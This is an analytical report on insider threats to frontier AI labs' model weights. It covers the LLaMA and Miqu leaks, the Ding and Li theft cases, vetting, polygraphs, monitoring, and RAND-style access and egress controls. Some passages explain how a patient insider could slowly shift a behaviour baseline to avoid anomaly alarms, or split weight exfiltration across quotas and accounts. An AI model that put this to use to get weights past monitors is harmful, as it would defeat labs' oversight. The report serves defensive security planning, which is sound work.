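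The closest real case of an employee acting on moral concern for a model is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In June 2022 he published his conversations with it, and Google fired him the following month for breaking its confidentiality rules. The transcripts suited his aim of convincing people, and he did not release the model's weights. Someone who wanted to keep a model from being deleted would need the weights.

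Nobody has published a count of lab employees who feel this way, but the moral question is no longer a fringe one. Anthropic has employed a researcher on the welfare of AI models since 2024, and in November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. This promise costs little to keep and gives a worried employee less reason to copy a model's weights to save it. It wouldn't help with someone like Marcus, who wants a copy for himself.

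### The weights that have leaked

As of early December 2026, no employee is publicly known to have leaked a frontier lab's weights for ideological reasons. Two well-known leaks involved important models, but both came from recipients outside the developer.

The first case was Meta's LLaMA, which *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes as one of the first models whose weights researchers could obtain. Meta announced it in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to its terms. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and programmers soon had smaller versions running on laptops. Meta never publicly identified the leaker, so we don't know the motive. In July 2023, Meta released the next version for almost anyone to download.

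In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had marked the copy, which helped to establish where the model came from but could not undo the leak.

Both leakers were probably insiders, though not the developers' own employees, and either might have believed in openness. They only needed to be among the people who received a copy, so they didn't have to spend years earning trust or get past the controls on a lab's own staff. Stricter rules for Meta's and Mistral's employees would have made no difference. But both companies had already decided to share these weights externally, so the leaks are poor evidence about the risk to a model that a lab keeps on its own servers.

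### Linwei Ding

The known thefts of AI secrets by employees appear to have been for personal gain. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect its AI chips. The Wire China's account of his trial describes a long search for a better job. From 2021 to early 2022, a recruiter introduced him to six companies in China, with little success. In May 2022 he spoke to the chairman of a Beijing startup, which soon offered to make him its chief technology officer. That same month he began uploading Google's confidential documents to a personal account. He later founded his own company in China while still working at Google.

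Ding took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The pages described Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. He took information about how to build the machines that train models, rather than model weights.

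Google missed a chance to stop Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video, accepted his denial that he had another job, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, while his intern swiped Ding's badge at the office in California to make it look as if he were there. Google's software was recording six million uploads and downloads a day. A member of its security team testified that Ding's way of copying had removed the labels the software relied on.

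Later that month someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented a startup in Beijing. About 19 months after the first uploads, Google suspended his access and went through his records. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned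 his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Loyalty to China may have played some part. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China develop world-class computing infrastructure, though people who apply for government support tend to write what the government wants to read. He told FBI agents that he had taken the notes "only for my career." The jury never heard this statement because the agents had not read him his rights. The timing supports his claim, since the uploads began when he had the prospect of a job.

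Ding's lawyer argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Google took about 19 months to uncover the theft and needed an outside tip, even though Ding had advertised his Google work on stage. A careful insider motivated by ideology, with no company to promote, might have gone undetected for longer.

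### Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes xAI's lawsuit against him. Li sold about $7 million of company shares in July 2025, and xAI says he copied trade secrets to his own devices on the day of the second sale. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI says that it found the copying on August 11 in a routine review of security logs, and that Li then admitted it in writing with his lawyer present.

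xAI accuses him of taking its entire source code, and federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. OpenAI withdrew its offer and Li never started there, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's account of the dispute. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for good. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything.

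If xAI's account is right, Li fits the familiar pattern of an employee who takes material when leaving. The log review found the copying after 17 days, much faster than Google's monitoring had worked. That is soon enough to sue over source code, but would be far too late to stop someone from putting weights online.

### What does the missing case show?

We should not expect to have seen many cases yet. Suppose that frontier labs have employed an average of 20,000 people over the four years since ChatGPT came out, or 80,000 person-years. American spies have come to light at a rate of about 0.9 a year for every million clearances. At that rate, we would expect 0.07 known cases at the labs. Even at ten times that rate, we would have about an even chance of seeing none.

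The absence of cases would be surprising only if the true rate were about 40 times the known rate. Three cases would then be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would face a new case about every five years. The figure of 20,000 employees is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Four years without a known case are compatible with either a tiny risk or one that any lab would take seriously.

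This calculation leaves out undiscovered leaks. Many American spies were active for five years or more before they were arrested, and most of today's lab employees haven't been in their jobs that long.

The lack of known cases is much better evidence about public leakers than about spies. Thousands of people would notice if a frontier model's weights appeared online, so we can be fairly confident that nobody has put them there, but we can't be as confident that nobody has stolen them secretly. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a security official at one lab had dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. That reasoning works only if the thieves would reveal what they stole. The consultants who gave this account said that American AI work was being stolen routinely, but the article gives no example of stolen weights.

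Labs may also keep quiet about breaches they find. A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. Executives told staff that April, but the public learned of it only from press reports in July 2024. An employee's betrayal would be at least as embarrassing, and a lab might prefer to dismiss the person without saying why.

Some explanations for the lack of cases are more reassuring. Employees who disagree with their lab can speak out, join a company that releases its weights, or start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. Many also own shares that a leak could make less valuable. These reasons not to leak would weaken if every leading lab kept its best models closed, or if employees came to believe that one government or company was about to gain permanent control.

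## Can vetting, monitoring or colleagues find a patient insider?

A lab can't count on every disaffected employee to resign or speak out, so it also has to look for the few who might leak. Governments have far more experience of this than AI companies. Herbig counted 107 known methods of detection for Americans who began spying since 1990. Surveillance made up 36% of them, tips 22%, telephone taps and confessions 9% each, offers to sell secrets 7%, and a mixture of less common methods the other 17%. Herbig's examples of the less common methods, which come from all periods, include captured documents, police searches over unrelated crimes and suspicious polygraph results, but not routine background checks.

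These are shares of methods rather than of people, because investigators may use several methods on one spy. Agencies also often conceal how they caught someone. The figures probably overstate how many spies surveillance finds, since investigators rarely follow a person until something else, such as a tip or an intercepted message, makes them suspicious. A private lab can't tap phones or intercept foreign messages, so it depends on checking its staff, monitoring its own computers and hearing from people who notice something wrong.

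### Checks at hiring

Standard commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field that draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. An investigation for a US security clearance also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and lying to the investigators can be a crime. Officials then compare the results with 13 guidelines on subjects such as debt, drinking, foreign influence and allegiance to the United States.

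Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of the 150 spies in their study had shown at least one of the listed concerns. Foreign attachments were the most common, at 44%, followed by debts that made the person willing to sell secrets, at 39%. Illegal drug use and heavy drinking each appeared in 27% of cases. Only 20% had shown allegiance to another country or cause, the concern most relevant to an ideological insider.

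The 80% figure does little to help identify spies, because many loyal people have debts, drink too much or have relatives abroad. Herbig and Wiskoff had no comparable figures for people with clearances who never spied, and they warn that these concerns do not predict espionage. At an AI lab, screening for foreign attachments alone would flag a large share of the researchers.

Timing is a more basic problem. Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that very few people seek access to secrets intending to betray them. Most people who betray secrets decide to do so later, so even a perfect check on their first day would find nothing. Hiring checks are better at catching impostors. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Verifying applicants' identities is cheap and would stop some planted employees.

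Psychological tests would add much more to the cost. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the published research, interviewed nine experts, and concluded that it would be premature for the Defense Department to test all its applicants. The tests take trained staff and a lot of time, and applicants who want the job have good reason to fake their answers. Baweja and colleagues recommended testing people in the riskiest posts first, and testing employees again later if a supervisor or colleague raises a concern.

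The traits in this research also don't fit many ideological insiders well. One set, the Dark Triad, is narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which describe manipulative people with little empathy. Someone who leaks a model because they think it will save lives may have none of these traits.

### Repeated checks and continuous evaluation

If people change after they are hired, an employer has to check them again. The traditional US system reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and those with lower clearances every 10 or 15. Herbig and Wiskoff thought the government should spend more on these later checks and less on screening new applicants, because the people who did the most damage had usually held positions of trust for some years.

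Later checks have often missed spies too. Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six Americans who received or kept a clearance while spying. James Clark had been part of a spy ring for ten years when he applied for a clearance in 1986. He lied about his two decades in radical and communist groups, got the clearance, and had it reaffirmed in 1992. Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant, passed a check in 1978 even though he had unexplained money and often worked late alone in the vault where his unit kept its secrets. Background investigators try to judge whether someone is reliable, and catching a spy takes different questions and methods.

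A check can still limit the damage without exposing the spy. Investigators reviewed David Boone, an Army codebreaker, in 1990 and removed his access because of his debts. They did not know that he had been working for the Soviet Union since 1988, and the FBI did not catch him until 1998, but for most of that time he had no new secrets to give away.

Some checks have made things worse. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer who worked on stealth aircraft, fell into debt in 1984 after his marriage failed. He feared that he would lose his clearance and his job at his upcoming five-year review. To get out of debt before the review, he tried to sell secrets to the Soviets, and the FBI caught him. A lab might avoid a case like this by giving employees a safe way to admit to such problems, but that would do little about an employee motivated by ideology.

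Continuous evaluation runs automated checks all the time instead of leaving long gaps between reviews. In 2002 PERSEREC was developing an early version that would search criminal, credit and travel records, and anything worrying could trigger a full investigation. Some people with serious problems had been leaving their jobs before their five-year review, and continuous checks could find them sooner. Herbig and Wiskoff also suggested continuing the checks for a time after someone left a sensitive job, with that person's permission, because several people had spied after leaving, using secrets they remembered or had kept.

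Continuous vetting has now largely replaced periodic reinvestigations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out background investigations for the US government, expects virtually all its customers to use continuous vetting instead in the 2027 fiscal year. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists a price of $7.65 a month per person, or $91.80 a year, which includes following up alerts and deciding what to do about them. At that price, covering 5,000 people would cost $459,000 a year, which is trivial for a frontier lab.

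The price is low because these checks cover so little. They find arrests, debts and other things that leave an official record, so they work best against insiders who are in obvious trouble. Ana Montes, Kendall Myers and Victor Manuel Rocha had no money troubles that would have set off an alert. A travel database might have shown that Montes flew to Madrid in 1985, but probably not that she went on to Cuba.

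### The polygraph and the problem of rare events

In a polygraph test, an examiner asks questions while a machine records bodily responses such as heart rate, then judges whether the person is lying. Both fear of being caught and ordinary nervousness about the test affect these responses. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies and concluded that polygraphs can detect lies about a specific event at rates well above chance, though well below perfection. Screening is harder because there is no specific event to ask about. The examiner has to ask something like whether the person has ever revealed a secret, and an honest employee may be unsure what counts.

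Even a fairly accurate test works poorly when the people it is meant to find are rare. The National Research Council illustrated this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy score of 0.90, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Polygraph screening is unlikely to score that high. The examiner can set the threshold so that people fail for weak signs of lying, or only for strong ones.

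| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| Loyal people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies caught | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,200 |

At the lenient threshold, the test catches most of the spies but also flags 16% of the loyal staff, so investigators would have to clear about 200 innocent people for every spy they found. At the strict threshold, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but most of the spies would pass and keep their jobs. Passing at the strict threshold barely lowers a person's chance of being a spy, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200.

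The result is worse at a company where insiders are rarer. Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees has one spy. The lenient threshold would flag about 800 loyal people and have an 80% chance of catching the spy, while the strict one would flag about 20 loyal people and have a 20% chance. If the lab has no spy, which is more likely given the known rates, everyone it flags is innocent.

Testing only the people with the most dangerous access reduces the number of false alarms. If 20 people can copy the weights, the lenient threshold would wrongly flag about three of them, and a lab could investigate three people properly. The lab would still need a way to clear them. Doctors often follow a crude screening test with a better one, but the National Research Council points out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. An agency may therefore have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal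 people, or pay for long investigations that find nothing.

A trained spy may also do better than these figures imply, because people can deliberately alter every response that a polygraph measures. The National Research Council called such countermeasures a potentially serious threat, particularly from major adversaries with the incentive and resources to train someone. Cuban intelligence trained Montes to use them.

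The best argument for the polygraph is that people's belief in it can deter spies from applying or persuade people to admit things they would otherwise hide, even if the machine is unreliable. But the same belief can lead managers to relax other precautions because everyone has passed. In 2003, the National Research Council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding that department's program to abolishing it.

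### Software that looks for unusual behavior

Monitoring software usually starts by recording what each employee normally does, such as how many files they open, what hours they work and how much data they send. It then raises an alarm when someone departs far enough from that pattern. This could work well against an employee who suddenly downloads a huge archive in the week before resigning.

Because theft is rare, monitoring has the same problem as the polygraph, but on a much larger scale. When Linwei Ding was taking documents from Google, the company's software was recording six million uploads and downloads a day. If only one harmless transfer in 10,000 had looked suspicious, security staff would have had 600 false alarms a day. Making the software less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more thefts.

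A patient insider has a further advantage, because monitoring software treats behavior that stays the same for years as normal. If somebody has read unrelated project files every Friday since joining the company, the software won't flag them for doing it this Friday. The insider can also change slowly. Suppose an employee opens about 40 files a day, and the alarm sounds when they open 30 more than their daily average over the previous 90 days. If the employee raises their daily count by one file each week, they will never be much more than six files above that average. After a year, they will be opening about 92 files a day without having set off the alarm.

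IRG's *Our Approach* argues that most insiders steal or damage things they can routinely access, which makes it hard for monitoring software to find anything unusual. IRG is a consultancy that sells a different method of assessing employees, so it has an interest in criticizing such software, but Edward Snowden's undetected copying supports its argument. A lab could have the same difficulty detecting theft by an engineer who regularly moves weights between servers.

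One remedy is to compare employees with others who do the same job instead of with their own past. This might have exposed Kendall Myers, since other analysts of Europe had little reason to open reports on Cuba. It would not have exposed Montes, because reading about Cuba was her job. It also works poorly in small research teams, where each person may have a unique task.

Copying a full set of weights is easier to notice than reading, because it moves so much data and few people have reason to do it. But someone has to act on the alert in time. xAI says it took 17 days to find Xuechen Li's copying, and Google's investigator accepted Ding's denial. Monitoring a lab's computers therefore requires investigators with enough time and authority to question a valued engineer, and their salaries may well cost more than the software.

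### Colleagues

Colleagues notice things that don't appear in any log. In 1986 Michael Allen, a clerk at an American naval base in the Philippines, was copying secret reports for Philippine intelligence. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, his colleagues reported him after noticing how much he photocopied, how freely he spent money and how he boasted about foreign agents. Naval investigators then filmed him stuffing documents into his clothes.

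Allen was careless, and his motive appears to have been business. But colleagues also helped to catch Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel partly because of a lifelong commitment to the country. They had noticed how eagerly he sought documents outside his field. When secret photographs of a Soviet ship appeared in a British magazine in 1984, Samuel Morison's colleagues could tell investigators whom to suspect, because he had been so curious about things unrelated to his work. In both cases, colleagues noticed what the man was doing with documents, without having to judge his opinions.

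Colleagues have seen suspicious behavior and not reported it. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, recalled that colleagues twice walked in while he was photographing secret papers, apologized for disturbing him, and left. In one opinion poll that Herbig and Wiskoff describe, people were evenly split between reporting a coworker's security violation at once and talking to the coworker first. Talking first is kinder if the violation was a mistake, but it would warn a spy.

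Employers have tried to make reporting easier by offering troubled employees help instead of punishment. Herbig and Wiskoff found that distrust limited these programs, because staff did not believe a government program would keep their problems confidential. A lab would face the same distrust if employees thought asking for help or criticizing the company could make them suspects.

It is hard to say how often colleagues know enough to prevent a theft. Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* cites a study of insider attacks on computer systems in finance. In 31% of the attacks, someone else knew specific details of the insider's plans or activities, and in 64% of those cases, the people who knew included coworkers. Coworkers therefore knew such details in about a fifth of all the attacks. The share is probably lower for spies, who have better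 reasons to keep quiet and are often trained to do so.

People outside the organization can be just as useful, since they gave the tips that exposed Chelsea Manning and Ding. A lab with a good staff hotline but no obvious way for outsiders to report concerns could miss its most important warning.

### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers tried to combine warning signs like these into a single model, which they published in a CIA journal in 2015. They divide the path to a harmful act into four elements:

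1. **Predisposition.** The person brings a vulnerability to the job, such as a psychiatric condition, a history of breaking rules or contact with a hostile group.
2. **Stress.** Something goes wrong at work, at home or with money.
3. **Concerning behavior.** The person begins to break rules, quarrel with colleagues or act strangely enough for others to notice.
4. **A poor response.** The employer ignores the problem or makes it worse, for example with a humiliating dismissal.

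The elements tend to occur in roughly this order, and the risk grows as they accumulate. Very few employees show all of them, and good management can still keep those who do from causing harm. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes a later version that also covers the steps insiders take to carry out the act.

Shaw and Sellers use Manning as one of their main examples. Four people who acted largely from belief make a harder test:

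| Insider | Predisposition | Stress | Concerning behavior | Employer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Long-standing psychological problems; contact with hackers | Family disruption; trouble in the Army | Posted a video of the inside of a secure room; reacted violently to counseling | Took away her weapon but not her access to secrets |
| Edward Snowden | Repeated counseling about his behavior at the CIA | A reprimand two weeks before the bulk copying began | Unusual use of storage | Reviewers never reached his CIA supervisors |
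| Ana Montes | Secret contact with Cuba before she joined the agency | None known at work when she began | Agitation during a crisis, 11 years after she joined | An inquiry into one incident cleared her |
| Klaus Fuchs | Communist past | Exile from Germany | None that colleagues noticed | Americans accepted British assurances |

The model fits Manning and Snowden, who leaked to the public, much better than Montes and Fuchs, who spied for foreign governments. Manning and Snowden had visible trouble at work before or during the leaks, while Montes and Fuchs spied for years without alarming a colleague. Shaw and Sellers mention Montes's childhood summers in Puerto Rico and her student year in Madrid as possible influences, but many loyal people have similar histories. These details look meaningful mainly because we know what she did later.

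Theodore Hall, who spied at Los Alamos, had no known breakdown or quarrel with the laboratory and thought he was preventing a war. Cases like his are hard to reconcile with Shaw and Sellers's claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." Counting his willingness to spy as a sign of poor adjustment would make the claim true by definition, and it would then not help anyone identify him in advance.

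Much of the supporting evidence also lacks a comparison with people who stayed loyal. For example, Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 20 of 24 convicted spies had problems with alcohol. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 27% of known spies had recently been through a crisis such as a divorce or a death in the family, but they caution that most people face some upset in any eight months or so. Baweja and colleagues call the model descriptive rather than predictive, and Shaw and Sellers accept that nobody has established how well such methods predict who will act.

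The employer's response may be the most useful part of the model, because a lab can control it. The CIA fired Edward Lee Howard after a failed polygraph led it to his drinking and drug use. He took revenge by spying for the Soviet Union, and fled there in 1985. Before Carney became a spy, he was miserable as a gay man in an Air Force hostile to homosexuality, and he asked his supervisors to take away his access to secrets. They sent him to counseling but left him in the job because he would be hard to replace. East German agents then gave him the acceptance he had wanted from his colleagues. These cases suggest removing access promptly when there is a real concern, while treating the person decently.

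### What a private lab may ask

A private company has much less freedom to question its staff than a government agency. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. The act exempts tests of an employee whom the company reasonably suspects of a specific theft, and tests that the federal government gives to staff of certain national security contractors. A lab therefore could not lawfully give all its researchers a polygraph.

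Other laws limit ordinary checks. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lab that hires a firm to investigate an applicant needs the person's written permission, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Before a job offer, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally prohibits medical questions and psychological tests designed to reveal a disorder. California, where several frontier labs are based, forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities or affiliations. A lab there can ask whether someone has shared confidential files, but screening people out for their views on AI policy would be legally risky.

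The law generally gives a lab more freedom to monitor what employees do with files on its computers than to investigate what they believe, especially if it tells them about the monitoring. The evidence also reasonably supports focusing on behavior, since beliefs have been a poor guide to who leaks.

### Clearances for AI researchers, or checks without one

Gekker and colleagues propose two ways to bring government vetting into AI labs. The government could put researchers who hold sensitive jobs through the national security clearance process. Or it could investigate them using only selected parts of that process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

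The investigation itself is cheap by the AI industry's standards. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, from a jobs website, gives a price of $5,890 for a Top Secret investigation in the 2026 fiscal year for agencies outside the Defense Department. A Secret investigation cost $415 in fiscal 2025. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has left its prices for initial investigations unchanged for 2027. At the Top Secret price, investigating 20 people with access to the weights would cost about $118,000, and investigating a company of 5,000 would cost about $29 million.

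Waiting for the investigation is likely to cost more than the investigation itself. Montes's took almost nine months, and by 2002 the Defense Department had what Herbig and Wiskoff called a "daunting backlog." The time varies with the government's workload and the complexity of a person's life, so people who have lived in several countries may wait longest. If a researcher on $500,000 a year had to wait six months with nothing useful to do, the lab would spend $250,000 in salary, more than 40 times the price of the investigation. The lab could avoid this expense by granting access before the investigation finished, but Montes got access that way and read secrets for months while investigators were still looking into her.

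A lab that wanted formal clearances would also need a government sponsor, approved facilities and trained security officers. In return, its cleared staff could see classified warnings about foreign services targeting them. These warnings would be valuable, since the decisive leads on all three Cuban spies came through the FBI. But only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, so a lab that required one for access to weights would have to exclude many of its researchers.

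Tailored checks could include foreign nationals and concentrate on what a lab can't find out for itself. It can already confirm a degree or a past job, but it can't search the government's intelligence files. The main obstacle is legal. Gekker and colleagues say governments and labs still need to work out what authority would allow parts of the clearance system to apply to private employment, and how the government would protect any company information it received. Applicants would also find it hard to challenge a bad result if the government could not tell them what was in the file.

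The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave government-style background checks only moderate support, ranking them tenth for cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security and leaving them out of the ten most important. Gekker and colleagues also warn that excessive personnel security can slow research and make a lab less attractive to talented people.

Whichever option a lab uses, Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating the checks periodically and whenever a person's access changes significantly. Checks at changes of access are well suited to catching a patient insider, who may spend years working toward a job that gives access to the weights. A new investigation just before that promotion would cover everything the person had done since joining, and the lab could still refuse them access.

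## How far do compartmentalization and limits on access reduce the risk?

Denying someone access to the weights keeps the weights safe from that person even if every check on them has failed. Most employees would lose little, because they need to use the model but don't need its weights. RAND's security levels rely heavily on restricting access. The table shows how the main controls tighten from SL2 to SL4 and SL5. The output limits it lists are RAND's examples, not firm rules.

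| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 and SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | Everyone whose work requires it, including the full development team | 100 can run their own code on the weights, 50 can work with them in a sealed room, 20 can copy them | No one or two people can reach the hardware without further approval; at SL5, everyone works under supervision |
| Copies | Researchers may make more on secured servers | A few central locations | Separate hardware; at SL5, a fully isolated network except for the public service |
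| Approval | None for each use, but the lab keeps a record | Two people for sensitive code; several, including an executive, for a full copy | Also a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to code that handles the weights |
| Egress limit | None | Under 1% of the weights a year from flexible research systems | Under 5% a year across all connections, enforced by hardware |
| Encryption | In storage and on public networks | As in SL2 | Also while the model is running |

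### Fewer copies and fewer people

At SL2, a researcher can copy the weights from one server to another, as long as the new copy gets the same protection. Copies accumulate, and if a team forgets one on a badly guarded server, an insider can use it to avoid the lab's other protections. At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few central places. An employee who needs a full copy, for a new data center for example, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive. An insider could no longer make a copy for a plausible reason and steal from it months later.

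RAND also recommends that no one have permanent access at SL3, so people have to renew their permissions. This is especially useful against a patient insider, because long-serving employees tend to keep permissions from jobs they no longer do.

### Using the weights without reading them

Limits this tight are practical only if everyone else can still do their work. RAND suggests three ways to let staff use the weights without being able to steal them.

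The most restrictive way to limit access is to allow only a small set of functions that the security team has checked. The public service needs only one, which takes in text and returns text. Researchers who retrain a model need two more. One runs data forward through the model and returns the result, and the other sends corrections backward so that the model can adjust its weights. The security team has to check how a thief could misuse each function. If a function returns even a single weight, a program could call it a trillion times and rebuild the whole model.

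For research that needs more freedom, a lab can let researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, while strictly limiting how much data comes out. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts. It also advises assuming that a thief needs only a tenth of the stored file or less, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. A tenth of a one-terabyte model is 100 gigabytes, which one researcher would need more than eight years to take, but all 50 together could take in two months.

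Fifty quotas also add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the file, far more than the 1% that RAND suggests for total output. A lab that copied these numbers should therefore cap combined output as well as each person's, because an insider who could use several colleagues' accounts would otherwise get the whole file out much sooner.

The third option is a sealed room. Inside, engineers can read the weights and run anything, but the computers have no network connection or working ports, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. An insider would be limited, as Ana Montes was, to memory and perhaps some paper. But the room is expensive, and RAND warns that it may become harder to be sure people aren't carrying hidden devices.

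### Egress limits on everything else

At SL4, the limit on output applies to every connection, including the public service. The lab enforces it with hardware, such as cables that cannot carry data any faster, so an administrator can't raise it by changing a setting. The thief then has to transfer the weights slowly, as described earlier.

Strict limits on outgoing data are hard to apply to a public service, which has to send out a lot of it. A yearly limit of five percent of a one-terabyte model would be 50 gigabytes, or about 1,600 bytes a second. A token of English text is about four characters, so the limit would allow roughly 400 tokens a second, enough for eight people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A lab could run many separate installations, but it would need an impractically large number to serve millions of customers.

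This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems, because a cluster that only stores weights or runs experiments can work while sending out very little data, but a public service can't. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

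For the public service, a lab could instead check that outgoing text is the model's own output. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether text from its live service came from a particular set of weights. Its stated purpose is to catch tampering, but a similar check might also catch someone disguising pieces of the weights as ordinary answers.

### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

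Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them. An administrator who controls the machine may then be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor has a protected area with its own decryption key, and only software that the lab has reviewed and digitally signed can run there. That software decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer. An administrator can still restart or unplug the machine but can't read what is in the protected area.

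RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step. In 2024, however, the versions available for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against tampering with the chip. The technique also shifts trust from the people who could previously read the memory to those who approve the signed software, because a bad version could release the weights. A patient insider would have good reason to seek a job on that team.

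### Separating research projects

A lab's training methods are spread through code, documents and people's heads, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the main principle for protecting those methods. This means a researcher on one project can't open another project's code or documents, join its meetings, or discuss it with the people working on it.

Compartmentalization limits how much one insider can give away. If a lab had ten equally valuable projects and each researcher knew only one, a spy would learn a tenth of the lab's methods instead of nearly all of them. Leaders who oversee every project would still know everything, as would some engineers who build shared systems. A spy can also learn more by changing teams every year or two, so a lab should be wary of letting people keep access to their old projects.

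Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its methods only at the equivalent of SL2. The weights are easier to protect, and restricting access to them inconveniences fewer people.

### How much does a shorter list help?

Suppose each person with access has the same chance, *p*, of leaking the weights in a given year, and that people decide independently. The chance that none of *n* people leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

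| Yearly chance that each person leaks | 1,000 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.005% |

The lower rate is close to the known rate of new American spies per security clearance, and the higher one is about a hundred times that. At either rate, cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50 removes about 95% of the risk. Each year, the lab avoids a 9% chance of disaster at the higher rate and a chance of about one in 1,000 at the lower. Even the smaller reduction might be worthwhile for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

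The calculation favors the shorter list because it assumes that the 50 people on it are no more likely to leak than the other 950. A slow insider works hard to get onto the list, and a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on the people it could identify there. If those 50 people were each five times as likely to leak, the yearly risk would be 2.5% rather than 0.5%, which is still about a quarter of the original 9.5%. On the other hand, a lab can vet and monitor 50 people much more carefully than 1,000.

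### What does a second approver add?

Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve sensitive actions, such as copying the weights. At SL3, RAND also requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, because an insider who could quietly change it alone could remove the restrictions it enforces. RAND stresses that there must be no emergency button or back door that bypasses the second person.

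If people's willingness to leak really is independent, requiring a second person's approval greatly reduces the risk. Suppose each of the 50 people on the list has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to leak the weights in a given year, so that the chance of at least one attempt is 0.5%. If the system picks the approver at random, the leak succeeds only if that person is also willing, which multiplies the risk by another 1 in 10,000 and lowers it to about 1 in 2 million a year. If the insider can choose the approver from all 49 colleagues, the risk is about 1 in 80,000 a year, because only one of them has to be willing.

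The trouble is that the approver doesn't have to be another spy. They only have to say yes.

| Chance that the approver agrees to a leaker's request | Yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
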